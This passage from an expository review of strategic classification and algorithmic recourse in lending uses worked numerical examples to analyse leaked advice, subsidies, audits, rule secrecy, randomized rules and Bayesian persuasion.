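Chen and colleagues tested the model on three datasets. One records whether law students passed the bar exam at the first attempt, and another whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. The third concerns credit, but it is unclear which dataset was used. The paper calls it German Credit, a standard dataset of loan applicants, but cites a study of credit card defaults as its source. Using the standard German data would also be a problem, because the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive of datasets, warns that the widely used version has severe errors in its coding.

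For each dataset, they ran the simulation 100 times with p set to 0.7. The cost of a change depended on how far an applicant's features had to move, and each run used randomly drawn weights for both real changes and copying. In general, as the decision-maker advised a larger share of rejected applicants, fewer people made real changes and more copied. Other values of p and another type of classifier gave similar results.

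The datasets are real, but nobody in them received advice, leaked it or copied it, and the costs are not estimates of real costs. The paper's formula for the rate of real change counts everyone who genuinely changes to match a public profile, even one meant for somebody else. The rules of the game are narrower, because they allow people without advice only to copy or do nothing. Under those rules, there should be no real changes when nobody gets advice, and the first few pieces of advice should increase the number. This difference probably helps to explain why the rate can start high and then fall. Counting the extra changes is reasonable, since an honest applicant can learn from a leak as easily as a dishonest one.

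The simulations also produced gaps between groups, mostly in favour of white students in the law school data, men in the income data and younger people in the credit data. The paper measures these gaps in how many people make real changes and in "social cost", the extra effort rejected people need when they aim for the easiest accepted profile they can see instead of the one the bank could have told them about. If the cutoff is 0.5 and the lowest public profile scores 0.56, everyone who wants to improve has to aim 0.06 too high. Social cost differs from the social burden of Milli and colleagues, which falls on qualified applicants.

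The paper introduces social cost as an average, but its formula gives a total. With only one feature, withholding adds the same cost for every rejected person in either group, so the gap between the groups' totals depends only on how many people the classifier rejected from each. The theory therefore supports the claim that withholding worsens the effects of unequal rejection, but it doesn't show that the added cost per rejected person is higher in one group than in the other.

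### Withholding without leaks

In the leak model, copiers can use only public profiles, so an applicant cannot pretend to have followed her own advice unless it has leaked, although a real applicant could do so immediately. Olckers and Walsh (2023), in *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse*, had already studied this simpler risk of applicants faking their own advice and found that a decision-maker offers recourse to everyone only in extreme cases.

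Each applicant in their model is either profitable or unprofitable, and nothing changes which. The bank estimates the probability q that an applicant is profitable. It earns 1 by accepting a profitable applicant, loses 1 by accepting an unprofitable one and gets 0 by rejecting either. It can also reject someone but explain what further steps would lead to acceptance. A profitable applicant carries on with probability u, and always succeeds if she does. An unprofitable one always carries on, and manages to pass as profitable with probability m. The bank's expected payoffs are

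- accept: q − (1 − q)
- give recourse: qu − (1 − q)m
- reject without recourse: 0

Comparing these, the bank gives recourse when

m/(u + m) < q < (1 − m)/((1 − m) + (1 − u))

If half of profitable applicants carry on and a fifth of unprofitable ones can fake their way through, this range runs from 29% to 62%. The bank accepts people above it outright and rejects people below it without giving recourse. If faking is impossible, the lower limit falls to zero and the bank gives recourse to everyone it rejects. If unprofitable applicants are at least as likely to get through as profitable ones, the bank gives recourse to nobody.

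The range moves up if defaults are expensive. With a gain of $1,000 and a loss of $4,000, the same calculation gives 62% to 86%. The applicant whom the bank turned down in the previous section because she had a 60% chance of repaying would fall just below this range.

Some people are worse off because the bank can give advice. In the original example, the bank would have accepted anyone above 50%, but it now asks those between 50% and 62% to take extra steps first, and some of the profitable applicants give up. If no profitable applicant ever gave up, the bank would lose nothing by making everyone take the extra steps, and it would accept no one outright.

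A bank gives recourse only to applicants it is unsure about, so a more accurate classifier leaves fewer people who receive it. Olckers and Walsh illustrated this with 250 loan applicants from the German Credit data. As they made the predictions more certain, the number of applicants who would get recourse fell from 94 to 59 and then to 31. Some of those who lost recourse were accepted outright, but others were rejected without it.

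Competition helps only some applicants. If two banks make the same estimates and an applicant prefers an immediate yes to a list of conditions, each bank has a reason to accept her before the other does. In the example, this lowers the level needed for outright acceptance from 62% to 55%. The lower limit stays at 29% because neither bank wants applicants below it, so neither gains by advising them.

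Advice in this model works as a test, and the bank benefits because it finds good borrowers whom its classifier had missed. In the leak model, the bank benefits because people become better borrowers. Both models lead to selective withholding despite this difference, which is some evidence for it. But neither includes estimates of how often real advice leaks or how often people fake following it, and Olckers and Walsh say they could only guess what would make recourse hard to manipulate, because lenders so rarely offer it.

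### Subsidies

*To Give or Not to Give?* proposes that governments or other outside bodies pay part of the cost of real improvement. An applicant chooses between improving and copying by comparing their costs, so lowering one of them may be enough to change the choice. Suppose copying would cost an applicant 0.3 and improving would cost her 0.5. A subsidy that covers half the cost of improving lowers it to 0.25, and she no longer wants to copy. If improving cost her 0.8, the same subsidy would lower it only to 0.4, and she would still copy.

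In the break-even case with p = 0.7 and three copiers, the bank can expect to gain from giving the advice if just one of the three matches the leaked profile honestly instead. If she becomes worth 0.6 to the bank, its expected gain rises from −0.24 to 0.46.

The paper proves that a larger subsidy never reduces the number of people who make real changes, as long as the set of public profiles stays the same. Under further assumptions about costs, a larger subsidy also improves the decision-maker's results. In the simulations, nearly everyone chose real change as the subsidy approached the full cost. These results don't account for the cost of the subsidy, which the paper leaves as an open question.

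The effect on inequality is harder to interpret because the paper uses its subsidy number inconsistently. It defines the number as the share of the cost removed, so a subsidy of 1 makes change free. But it later calls subsidies of 0.4 or less strong and those of 0.6 or more weaker, which makes sense only if the number is the share applicants still pay. One of the proofs also uses it that way. On this reading, the gaps between groups shrank considerably when applicants paid 40% of the cost or less, and could grow when they paid 60% or more. This fits the paper's explanation that a small subsidy mainly helps people who could almost afford to improve without it, most of whom belong to the group that was already better off.

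With a subsidy, nobody needs to catch the fakers, but the subsidy has to make improvement easier without also making faking easier. Free classes on managing debt probably do this, while cash for applicants who report having paid off a debt would require checking those reports. The results also depend on the bank keeping its rule. In the example based on Hu and colleagues' work, the bank instead raised its threshold in response to a subsidy.

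### Audits and false accusations

A bank can make misreporting riskier instead of making improvement easier. In *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification*, Estornell, Chen and colleagues studied a decision-maker who publishes the rule and then audits some of the applications that pass. Anyone caught misreporting loses the acceptance and pays a fine.

They proved that the best policy is to give every accepted file the same chance of an audit, even if some files look more suspicious than others. A faker can report any accepted profile, and will choose the one that the bank audits least. Extra audits of other profiles don't deter fakers, so the bank does best to raise the lowest chance of an audit as far as its budget allows, which makes all the chances equal. This policy is best whether the bank wants profit or wants as many people as possible to improve, and in either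 case the bank doesn't need to know how hard it is for each applicant to improve.

If acceptance is worth 1, the fine is C and the bank audits a fraction a of accepted files, faking has an expected cost of a(1 + C). Applicants prefer to improve if that costs less. With one file in ten audited and a fine of 1, only people who can improve for less than 0.2 will. With a fine of 9, the expected cost of faking equals the value of acceptance, so nobody gains by it.

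The bank may also want to spend part of its audit budget on subsidies, so they don't always need an outside sponsor. It gains by doing so whenever some amount of spending would cut the cost of improvement by a larger share than it cuts the audit budget. If spending b divides the cost by b + 1, for instance, a bank with a budget of B should spend (B − 1)/2 on subsidies, which is nearly half the budget if B is large. But when some applicants value acceptance more than others, the bank's interests can diverge from those of a decision-maker that wants as much improvement as possible.

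Estornell and colleagues proved that larger audit budgets and higher fines improve results for the decision-maker but worsen them for the average applicant, because they remove faking as an easy way to get accepted. Total fines are highest at moderate levels of enforcement, when many applicants still fake and the decision-maker catches a good number of them.

All these results assume that audits are always accurate. If an audit wrongly finds an honest applicant guilty 2% of the time, some honest people will be punished, because the bank audits every accepted file at the same rate. Suppose the bank accepts 1,000 people, 50 of whom have faked their files, and audits 100 at random. It will catch about five fakers and wrongly accuse about two honest people. If the fine is then raised until nobody fakes, the bank will still wrongly accuse about two people.

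Higher fines concentrate this harm on fewer people without reducing it. The bank could make faking worthless by auditing everyone and imposing no fine, and one honest applicant in 50 would then wrongly lose an acceptance. Or it could audit one applicant in ten and set the fine at nine times the value of an acceptance. One honest applicant in 500 would then lose the acceptance and also pay the fine. The average loss to honest applicants is the same in both cases. Chen, Estornell, Vorobeychik and Liu, who all worked on the auditing paper, later cited the risk of punishing truthful people as a reason to prefer subsidies.

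### Detecting fakes

Barsotti, Koçer and Santos, in *Transparency, Detection and Imitation in Strategic Classification*, simulated a bank that looks for false information instead of auditing at random. Each person has a real feature, such as actual income, and a reported one that the bank uses. Rejected people learn the cutoff more or less precisely, then decide whether to raise the real figure or only the reported one. When detection was weak, precise information led to more false positives because people close to the cutoff faked just enough to pass, but this increase disappeared when detection was effective.

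In the simulations, the chance of detection rises with the size of the lie. If the reported figure differs from the real one by f, on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance is f to the power 1/φ, where φ measures how effective detection is. A lie of 0.1 has about a 46% chance of detection when φ is 3, 10% when φ is 1 and 0.1% when φ is one third. This is a problem for recourse because a decision-maker who tells people the smallest change they need also reveals the smallest lie they need, which is the hardest to catch. Under this formula a truthful report has no chance of detection, so this model too leaves out false accusations.

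Barsotti and colleagues also found that imitation reduced the number of false positives. This does not contradict the result on leaks, because people in their model imitate how much others adjust their figures, not a profile that is sure to pass. Someone close to the cutoff who imitates people too far away to bother will make a smaller change and may fall short. Someone far away who imitates people near the cutoff will fake a little and still fail. Copying a leaked profile avoids both failures, so this result is no reason for a bank to worry less about leaks. Barsotti and colleagues did not test whether a bank could detect such copying, which would be difficult from the files alone because an honest person who followed the advice would submit the same figures.

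### Whether a better rule could replace silence

The bank in *To Give or Not to Give?* trains its classifier as though nobody will game it and doesn't adjust the classifier when people do, so its main defence is withholding recourse. In the basic model of strategic classification, the decision-maker can instead set a stricter cutoff and let people respond.

The bank from the previous section, whose scores are evenly spread and equal to each applicant's chance of repaying, illustrates the difference. Suppose that everyone learns of any advice it gives, that people will raise their scores by up to 0.2 to get a loan, and that half of those who do so really improve while half fake. Repaid loans and defaults again count equally. For the last two lines of the table, we also assume that the bank can reliably stop fakes and that everyone who would have faked improves instead.

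| Policy | Cutoff | Applicants who get a loan | Repaid loans minus defaults, per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.5 | 50% | 25 |
| Advice | 0.5 | 70% | 23 |
| Advice and a stricter cutoff | 0.7 | 50% | 27 |
| Advice and no fakes | 0.5 | 70% | 25 |
| Advice, no fakes and a slightly stricter cutoff | 0.6 | 60% | 28 |

If the bank cannot move its cutoff from 0.5, it does better to withhold advice, however small the share of people who fake. If it can raise the cutoff to 0.7, it does better to give advice, however small the share who improve. In this example, the bank gains by withholding recourse only because its cutoff is fixed.

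As in the previous section, applicants gain nothing from the stricter rule, because the same people get loans as under silence and some of them have to pay for a higher score. Stopping fakes helps applicants more, because people who start below 0.5 can then get loans. Apart from the cost of the checks, this leaves the bank no worse off than under silence. But the bank would earn 29 by combining the checks with a cutoff of 0.7, so it has no reason of its own to set the cutoff at 0.6.

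A bank might also have practical reasons to leave its rule unchanged. Estornell and colleagues also keep the classifier fixed. They say that regulators typically expect a bank to show that its model predicts well and to apply it consistently to everyone for some time. They also want to spare qualified people the burden of a stricter rule. And a stricter rule works only if enough people learn how to meet it. In the example, if fewer than two thirds of those who start between 0.5 and 0.7 found out how to reach the new cutoff, the bank would earn less than if it kept the old cutoff and stayed silent.

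The effect of a law requiring advice would therefore depend on whether the bank could change its cutoff. If it could, it would raise the cutoff to 0.7, and applicants would gain nothing from the law. If it had to stay at 0.5, its result would fall from 25 to 23, and it would gain by spending up to 2 on checks that stopped the fakes. A bank free to say nothing already gets 25 at that cutoff, so it has no reason to pay for the checks.

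## Theory: what happens when the rule is kept secret

When a bank keeps its rule secret, people can still respond to it by guessing at the rule from other applicants' results. In Germany, a project gathered data from the public to reverse-engineer SCHUFA, a secret credit-scoring system.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, asked whether a bank in this position does better to stay silent or to publish. Their bank uses a rule designed to withstand gaming and assumes that applicants will respond almost as if they knew it. They call this bank optimistic, because applicants can only respond to an estimate. The price of opacity is the extra error that results:

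price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Here f is the bank's rule, f̂ is what applicants believe it is, and err(f, f̂) is the share of people whom f misclassifies after they respond to f̂. If the price of opacity, err(f, f̂) − err(f, f), is positive, the bank would make fewer errors by publishing its rule.

### Small mistakes with large effects

In the cutoff example from the first section, applicants with scores of 0.5 or more are qualified, and nobody will inflate their score by more than 0.2. A bank that publishes a cutoff of 0.7 makes no errors.

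Suppose the bank keeps the cutoff of 0.7 secret and applicants believe it is 0.65. Those who start between 0.45 and 0.65 pay to reach 0.65, and those between 0.65 and 0.7 think they have already passed. The bank rejects them all, including every qualified person who started between 0.5 and 0.7. These qualified people make up 20% of the population, and they are denied loans because applicants were wrong about the cutoff by 0.05. Applicants also spend as much in total as they would have under the published rule, but none of those who spend anything gets a loan.

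If applicants believe the cutoff is 0.75, the damage is smaller. Those who start between 0.55 and 0.75 change more than they need to, but they get in. Only those between 0.5 and 0.55 think the cutoff is out of reach and stay where they are, so the bank wrongly rejects 5%.

When the guess is too low, the size of the mistake hardly matters. A guess of 0.699 also produces a 20% error, because people stop just short of the real cutoff. If applicants guess separately and are equally likely to guess too high or too low, the error approaches 10% rather than zero as the guesses improve. Applicants could protect themselves by aiming higher than their best guess. If they all guessed 0.69 but treated 0.74 as the cutoff, the bank would wrongly reject only 4%. Ghalme and colleagues leave more detailed models of cautious applicants to later work.

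Recourse would correct most of the errors. Suppose applicants have aimed for 0.65, and the bank then tells everyone it rejected what the cutoff is and lets them apply again. The qualified people who stopped at 0.65 need only another 0.05, which costs them 0.25, so they get in. But so do the unqualified people who started between 0.45 and 0.5, because they have also reached 0.65 already. Errors fall from 20% to 5%, whereas publishing the cutoff at the start would have prevented all of them.

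### When secrecy costs accuracy and when it helps

For a given rule, secrecy can turn an applicant's acceptance into a rejection, but never the reverse. If she would be rejected even with the rule published, then no change worth making would get her accepted, and guessing wrongly about the rule doesn't alter that. A rejection caused by secrecy is a new error if the applicant is qualified and corrects an existing error if she is not.

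Ghalme and colleagues use this to give a sufficient condition for a positive price. If E is the set of people whose verdict secrecy changes, the price is positive whenever

P(E) > 2 × err(f, f)

Keeping the rule secret reduces accuracy if it changes the decision for more than twice as many people as the published rule would misclassify. Suppose the published rule would misclassify 5% of applicants and secrecy changes the decision for 12%. At most 5% of applicants can have errors corrected, so at least 7% are newly misclassified, and accuracy falls by at least 2 percentage points. Secrecy can also reduce accuracy when it changes fewer decisions, if most of the people affected are qualified.

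Keeping the rule secret can reduce errors when the published rule would let in many unqualified people. This is the case for a bank that ignores gaming and sets its cutoff at 0.5. The table compares its errors with those of a bank that uses a cutoff of 0.7.

| What applicants do | Errors with a cutoff of 0.5 | Errors with a cutoff of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Have no idea of the rule and stay put | 0% | 20% |
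| Guess 0.05 too low | 0% | 20% |
| Guess 0.05 too high | 15% | 5% |
| Know the cutoff | 20% | 0% |

The bank gains by keeping applicants ignorant when the cutoff is 0.5, because everyone with a reason to game the score is unqualified. If the cutoff is 0.7, everyone with a reason to game the score is qualified, and the bank needs them to know what score to aim for. Ghalme and colleagues also found a negative price of opacity in a simulation where scores came from two overlapping bell curves, and it stayed negative as applicants' estimates improved.

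A bank that knew how applicants misjudged its rule could adjust its cutoff to allow for their mistakes. If they always guessed 0.05 too low, a cutoff of 0.5 would produce no errors, and if they always guessed 0.05 too high, a cutoff of 0.65 would produce none. Ghalme and colleagues proved that a decision-maker with this knowledge can learn a nearly optimal secret rule from enough data. They consider this case less realistic, since a bank that hides its rule usually can't tell what people believe about it.

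### Tests with simulated applicants

Ghalme and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data in which scores followed a bell curve and half the applicants were qualified. Each simulated applicant saw between 4 and 4,096 other people's scores and the bank's decisions on them, and estimated the cutoff from these. With very few examples, the price of opacity was about 0.5. It fell to about 0.3 with 100 examples and then stayed there, although applicants' estimates were already very accurate with about 30.

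The price of opacity may have stopped falling because, as in the cutoff example, even a tiny underestimate leaves people short of the line. In a related simulation, the price was about 0.35 in roughly half the trials and zero in the others. If half the applicants are qualified, the price in a setting like this cannot exceed one half, because the only new errors are rejections of qualified people. Ghalme and colleagues state that it can approach 1, which can't be right in that case.

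Their second test used 20,222 loans from Prosper, an American lending platform where people borrow from one another. The rule used six features that borrowers can change, such as their available credit and how much of their card limits they use. An ordinary classifier was 84% accurate when nobody changed their features, and the robust rule came close to this when applicants responded with full knowledge of it. When applicants had to learn the rule from a few examples, the robust rule was about 9 percentage points less accurate, the same loss as if nobody had responded. With 4,096 examples each, it was still about 4 points less accurate.

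Applicants who had seen few examples suffered most. Among deserving borrowers whom the published rule would have accepted, the secret rule rejected roughly half of those with the least information. Prosper also recorded social connections between its users, so Ghalme and colleagues could simulate what particular people would learn from their contacts. One borrower would have been approved if she had left her application alone. But the platform had rejected nearly all of her contacts, and she drew the wrong lesson from their rejections, changed her features and was rejected too. Another borrower could have made the necessary change but had few connections, wrongly thought the change was out of reach and did nothing.

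This test uses real features and connections but simulated responses. The data cover only funded loans, and the "right" answer for each borrower is the platform's own credit grade, not whether the borrower repaid. The test is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on having a single feature and a neat cutoff, but weaker evidence about how large the effect would be for a real lender.

### Applicants who go by past rules

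Sometimes secrecy only delays when people learn the rule. A university may not announce this year's admission cutoff, for example, but applicants can look up last year's. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies applicants who know every past rule but not the current one.

In their model, people apply one at a time, and the decision-maker can change its rule after each decision. Applicants respond to a weighted average of the past rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it. They consider almost nothing but the latest rule if γ is close to 0, but also give weight to much older rules if it is close to 1.

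Suppose a lender has for years asked a certain kind of applicant for a large deposit and now wants a guarantor instead. Each applicant can arrange only one of the two and chooses whichever has more weight in the average. With γ = 0.9, the new requirement outweighs the old one only after the lender has used it seven times, so the first seven qualified applicants of this kind bring a deposit and are wrongly rejected. With γ = 0.99, the lender wrongly rejects the first 69. If it had announced the change, it would have rejected none of them.

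Shao and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, secrecy multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by a factor on the order of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. After correcting its rule, the decision-maker can keep making mistakes while it waits, with the new rule in place, for applicants' memories of the old one to fade.

Secrecy can also increase the number of mistakes the bank makes while learning whom to accept, depending on how many kinds of applicants could make their files look the same. When the rule is public, an applicant who cannot change her file enough to be accepted has no reason to change it at all, so if the bank rejects her and later finds out that she was qualified, it knows what kind of applicant it misjudged. When the rule is secret, she may change her file and still be rejected. If ten kinds of applicants could have produced the file she submitted,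 the bank doesn't know which of the ten to treat differently next time. In the worst case, it makes about ten times as many mistakes before it gets the rule right.

Each of these factors is unavoidable in some situations. Shao and colleagues also give a method that limits the increase to roughly the product of the two factors, but it is an open problem whether an increase that large is ever unavoidable.

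These are worst-case results, in which an opponent chooses the applicants and settles every tie against the bank. They also assume that one of the candidate rules would make no mistakes, and that the bank doesn't choose its rules at random. Secrecy is only one source of the factor for similar-looking files, which also arises under a public rule if people who have no chance of acceptance change their files anyway.

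The model optimistically assumes that the bank always finds out whether its decision was right. A real lender seldom learns whether someone it rejected would have repaid. On the other hand, a bank that started with the right rule and never changed it would make no mistakes in this model, since past rules would be a perfect guide to the current one. The results therefore apply to a bank that is still learning and have little bearing on one whose secret rule has been stable for years.

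### Rules drawn at random

A bank can also keep applicants uncertain by drawing its rule at random for each one. It might announce only the odds, or it might also tell each applicant, before she responds, which rule it has drawn.

In the cutoff example, suppose the bank announces that it will draw each applicant's cutoff uniformly at random from between 0.4 and 0.6. Within this range, raising a score by 0.1 improves the chance of acceptance by 50 percentage points, a benefit of 0.5 that is cancelled by a cost of 0.5. Applicants therefore have no reason to game their scores, and none do. The bank wrongly accepts 2.5% of applicants and wrongly rejects another 2.5%. A fixed, published cutoff of 0.65 would also misjudge 5% in total, but it would impose a social burden of about 0.11 on qualified applicants.

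The bank has to keep the draw itself secret for this to work. If it told applicants their cutoffs, they would game the system to reach them, and the error rate would rise to 20% on average. Braverman and Garg had earlier shown that random rules can improve accuracy when there is only one feature, and that the best random rules give people no reason to game.

Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, found that a decision-maker who is still learning can do better by revealing the draw. In their model, an opponent who knows the odds chooses who applies next and tries to cause as many errors as possible. If the bank hides the draw until the applicant has responded, in some cases it makes many times as many errors as the best single rule, however long it continues. The multiple grows with the number of ways people can change their files. If the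 bank reveals the draw after the opponent has chosen the applicant but before she responds, its average error approaches that of the best rule over time.

This surprised Ahmadi and colleagues, because hiding random choices from an opponent helps in ordinary prediction problems. Here, though, the applicant and the opponent are different parties. The applicant wants to be accepted, and her response is easy to predict if she knows the rule. Telling her the rule gives the bank more control over what she does, while the opponent learns the random choice too late to use it.

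In their method, the bank announces at random moments that it will accept the next applicant whatever her file looks like. She then has no reason to change anything, so the bank sees her real features and can work out how each of its candidate rules would have judged her. If the bank kept the decision secret, she might still disguise her file, and the bank would learn less. The drawback is that the bank has to accept some people it should have rejected.

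Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) improved on these results in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*. Against an opponent who can adapt to the bank's past choices, the earlier method's extra errors over T applicants grew roughly in line with T to the power 3/4. With the new method, they grow in line with the square root of T. For a million applicants, ignoring constants and smaller terms, that is about 1,000 extra errors instead of 32,000. The new rate matches the best possible rate when nobody games the rule.

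Hutton and colleagues also showed that randomness doesn't always help. If one of the candidate rules is perfect and the bank judges enough people, the minimum number of mistakes that earlier work had proved for methods without randomness also applies to random methods in some cases. Random methods can do better when there are fewer applicants.

These findings are compatible with the cutoff example, where the bank already knows how scores are distributed and what gaming costs, so it can choose odds that remove the incentive to game. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that even a rule that removes this incentive can have a high error rate if an opponent picks the applicants.

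### Groups that learn different things

People mostly learn about a secret rule from others like themselves. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) models applicants who see the features and scores of only those earlier applicants who belong to their own group. The applicants can work out how the score depends on features that vary within the group. They are cautious, so they spend no effort on changes whose effect they cannot estimate.

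The decision-maker in this model chooses the weights in its score to bring about as much real improvement as possible across both groups. Bechavod and colleagues proved that these weights can still leave one group less qualified than before.

Suppose, for example, that the ability to repay depends only on savings. In group A, people with an extra $1,000 in savings always have two more bank accounts, while in group B such people always have two fewer. Changing savings by $1,000 is as hard as opening or closing an account, and all changes take group B half as much effort as group A. Among weights of the same overall size, those that produce the most total improvement then add points for each $1,000 saved and subtract points for each account, in a ratio of 3 to 2.

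In group B, someone with an extra $1,000 scores 7 points more, so people learn that saving raises their score. In group A, someone with an extra $1,000 scores 1 point less, because the additional accounts lower the score by more than the savings raise it. People in group A conclude that those with less money score higher, so they reduce their savings. If the bank had published the same weights, both groups would have seen that they should save more and close accounts.

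Bechavod and colleagues proved that neither group gets worse if both face similar costs, or if what they know overlaps very little. They also put an upper limit on the gap in improvement, based on the difference between the parts of the rule that each group can learn.

In *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, Avasarala, Wang and Ziani model a decision-maker who controls how accurate people's information about the rule is. Everyone receives a version of the rule with random noise added, and one group can change its features more easily than the other. Some applicants are naive and take the noisy version at face value.

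Suppose the score gives 1 point for each unit of a single feature, and a change of x units costs x²/2 for the richer group and x² for the poorer one. With exact information, the richer group gains 0.5 on average after costs and the poorer group gains 0.25. If the information has noise with a standard deviation of 1, neither group gains anything on average. If the standard deviation is 2, the richer group loses 1.5 and the poorer group 0.75, because richer people make larger changes in response to bad information. The gap narrows as noise is added, but in this example it closes only when neither group benefits. Each group does best with full information, so using noise to close the gap involves a trade-off, which Avasarala and colleagues acknowledge.

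Their other applicants are Bayesian, meaning they combine what they hear with what they already believed and give less weight to noisier information. For them the gap is bounded, and it is often smallest at an intermediate level of transparency. In the same example, suppose that applicants' first guess is correct but their uncertainty about it has a standard deviation of 1. The gap is then 0.25 if they hear the exact rule or nothing, and it is smallest, at about 0.19, if the noise also has a standard deviation of 1. Again, the gap narrows because noise hurts both groups and hurts the richer one more, so this is a weak argument for being vague.

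Disclosure does more for equality when the poorer group also starts out knowing less. Avasarala and colleagues describe cases like this in which better information narrows the gap in scores. If the richer group knows less, better information can widen the gap, because that group can make more use of it.

### The case for secrecy

*Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016) defines the price of transparency as the decision-maker's error when the rule is public divided by its error when the rule is secret. The paper assumes that people report truthfully if the rule is secret, so this ratio can never be below 1.

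One of their examples is a professor who writes a letter for a student applying for an academic job. The professor wants the hiring committee to think somewhat better of the student than the facts justify. The committee knows roughly how much professors exaggerate and corrects for it, but it cannot recover everything the exaggeration hides. In this model, the person who supplies the information moves first and the decision-maker responds, the reverse of the usual order in strategic classification. If the professors' bias varies as much as the students' real quality and is unrelated to it, the formula implies that a committee sorting candidates into two classes has an average squared error about 1.5 times what it would be with truthful letters.

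Akyol and colleagues assume that secrecy works perfectly, while Ghalme and colleagues assume that the rule leaks and that the bank still uses one designed for people who know it. Their results depend on these assumptions. In the cutoff example, a bank that could keep its rule completely secret would use a cutoff of 0.5, not 0.7, and make no errors. Qualified applicants would also be better off, because they would get their loans without having to raise their scores. The published cutoff of 0.7 is just as accurate but imposes a social burden of 0.2. The positive prices of opacity that Ghalme and colleagues report are therefore an argument against hiding a strict rule, but they do not show that publishing is better than using the best secret rule.

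The choice then depends on how likely the cutoff is to leak. If everyone learns that it is 0.5, the bank wrongly accepts 20% of applicants. If the best rule the bank could publish would misjudge 5%, the secret rule would produce fewer errors on average as long as the chance of a complete leak was below one in four. Partial leaks complicate this calculation, since applicants who guess slightly too high do almost as much damage as those who know the cutoff.

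Field evidence also suggests that secrecy has some value. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) found that disclosure reduced predictive performance by about 23% for standard rules and 8% for a rule designed to withstand gaming. But a secret rule works well only while people do not change their features, so a bank that relies on one gives up any real improvements applicants might have made had they known what to do. The bank could also disclose only part of its rule. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) studies decision-makers who choose both the rule and what to reveal about it, and starts from the observation that transparency can help them even when full disclosure is not the best policy.

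## Theory: disclosing only part of the rule

Most lenders disclose only part of their rule. Avasarala and colleagues point out that credit scoring companies say which features count and how much weight they carry, but not how they compute those features. How people respond to a partial disclosure depends on what they believe about the rest of the rule, and Podimata notes that there is no standard model of those beliefs. In some models, the lender recommends an action to each applicant. In others, it publishes a list of possible rules that includes the real one, and applicants either consider how likely each rule is or act only if success is certain.

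### Recommending an action

Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse*, study a bank that keeps its rule secret but tells each applicant what to do. They model this as Bayesian persuasion, which the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011. In Bayesian persuasion, an informed party decides in advance how it will report what it learns, to influence someone else's choice. The game has four steps.

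1. Before the bank trains its rule, it shares a prior with the applicant. This means that they assign the same probabilities to the rules that training might produce.
2. The bank announces a policy, which sets out what it will recommend under each possible rule, or with what probability.
3. The bank trains the rule and makes the recommendation that its policy prescribes.
4. The applicant knows the policy, so she can work out what the recommendation implies about the rule. She then does whatever she expects to be best for her.

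The policy has to be incentive-compatible, which means that an applicant who hears a recommendation cannot expect to do better by ignoring it. For every action a that the bank might recommend and every alternative a′,

E[u(a) | the bank recommends a] ≥ E[u(a′) | the bank recommends a]

where u is the value of the decision she gets minus the cost of her action.

The main example is an applicant who could pay off a debt. In the numbers added here, acceptance is worth 1 to her and paying costs her 0.5. The payment is decisive under some possible rules, meaning she gets the loan only if she pays. Under the others it makes no difference, because she would be accepted or refused either way. She and the bank both put the chance that it is decisive at 30%, and the bank wants her to pay in every case.

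If the bank says nothing, paying brings her an expected benefit of 0.3 at a cost of 0.5, so she doesn't pay. If the bank publishes the rule, she pays when the payment is decisive, which is 30% of the time. But the bank could also recommend paying whenever the payment is decisive, and with probability q when it is irrelevant. She will follow this advice as long as it leaves at least a 50% chance that the payment is decisive:

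0.3/(0.3 + 0.7q) ≥ 0.5

This holds for any q up to 3/7. At q = 3/7, the bank recommends paying 60% of the time, and she pays every time it makes that recommendation.

| What the bank does | Chance that she pays | Her expected gain from paying |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0% | 0 |
| Recommends, with q = 3/7 | 60% | 0 |
| Recommends, with q = 1/7 | 40% | 0.10 |
| Publishes the rule | 30% | 0.15 |

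Harris and colleagues conclude that neither side is worse off in expectation than under silence. The applicant can ignore the recommendation and act on her prior, so she follows it only if she expects to do at least as well. The bank's best policy is at least as good for it as silence or full disclosure, because it could always recommend what she would have done under either.

This guarantee, however, is only relative to silence. The applicant does better under full disclosure than under any policy that sometimes recommends an irrelevant payment. At q = 3/7, half of the payments she makes have no effect on the loan decision, and the bank's advice leaves her no better off than if it had said nothing. These recommendations are not always recourse, because following them may not change the decision.

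The imbalance can be much greater. If paying cost 0.1 and had a 9% chance of changing the decision, she would never pay under silence and would pay 9% of the time under full disclosure. Under the bank's best policy she would pay 90% of the time, and nine in ten of those payments would have no effect on the loan. Harris and colleagues use cases like this to prove that the bank's best policy can outperform both silence and full disclosure by almost the largest possible margin. They assume that both sides want her to be more creditworthy, so a payment that doesn't win her the loan may still benefit her, which isn't true of every action a decision-maker might want.

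They also tested the idea on data about 9,282 customers with home equity credit lines. In every setting, the bank did at least as well with recommendations as with silence or full disclosure, and on average its advantage was larger when applicants were less certain about the rule. But they made up the four actions and their costs, and counted every action as equally good for the bank. The test therefore measures how often recommendations get simulated people to act, and it doesn't show whether real borrowers become more likely to repay.

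### Whether applicants would follow the advice

A recommendation influences an applicant only if she trusts the bank to keep to its policy. Even if the bank trains its rule and finds that the payment is irrelevant, it still wants her to pay, so it is tempted to recommend paying every time. If she expects this, she learns nothing from the recommendation. She falls back on her 30% estimate and doesn't pay, and the bank loses its whole advantage. Harris and colleagues argue that the bank can commit itself because it announces the policy before training the rule, but this timing alone doesn't stop it from departing from the policy later.

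The bank's advice can still work if she partly distrusts it. Suppose she thinks there is a one in five chance that the bank will disregard its policy and recommend paying regardless of the rule. The bank can then lower q from 3/7 to 2/7, which keeps the overall chance of an irrelevant recommendation the same, and she will still follow the advice. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) show in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* that the gains from persuasion are robust to imperfect commitment under a condition that nearly all models with finitely many possibilities meet.

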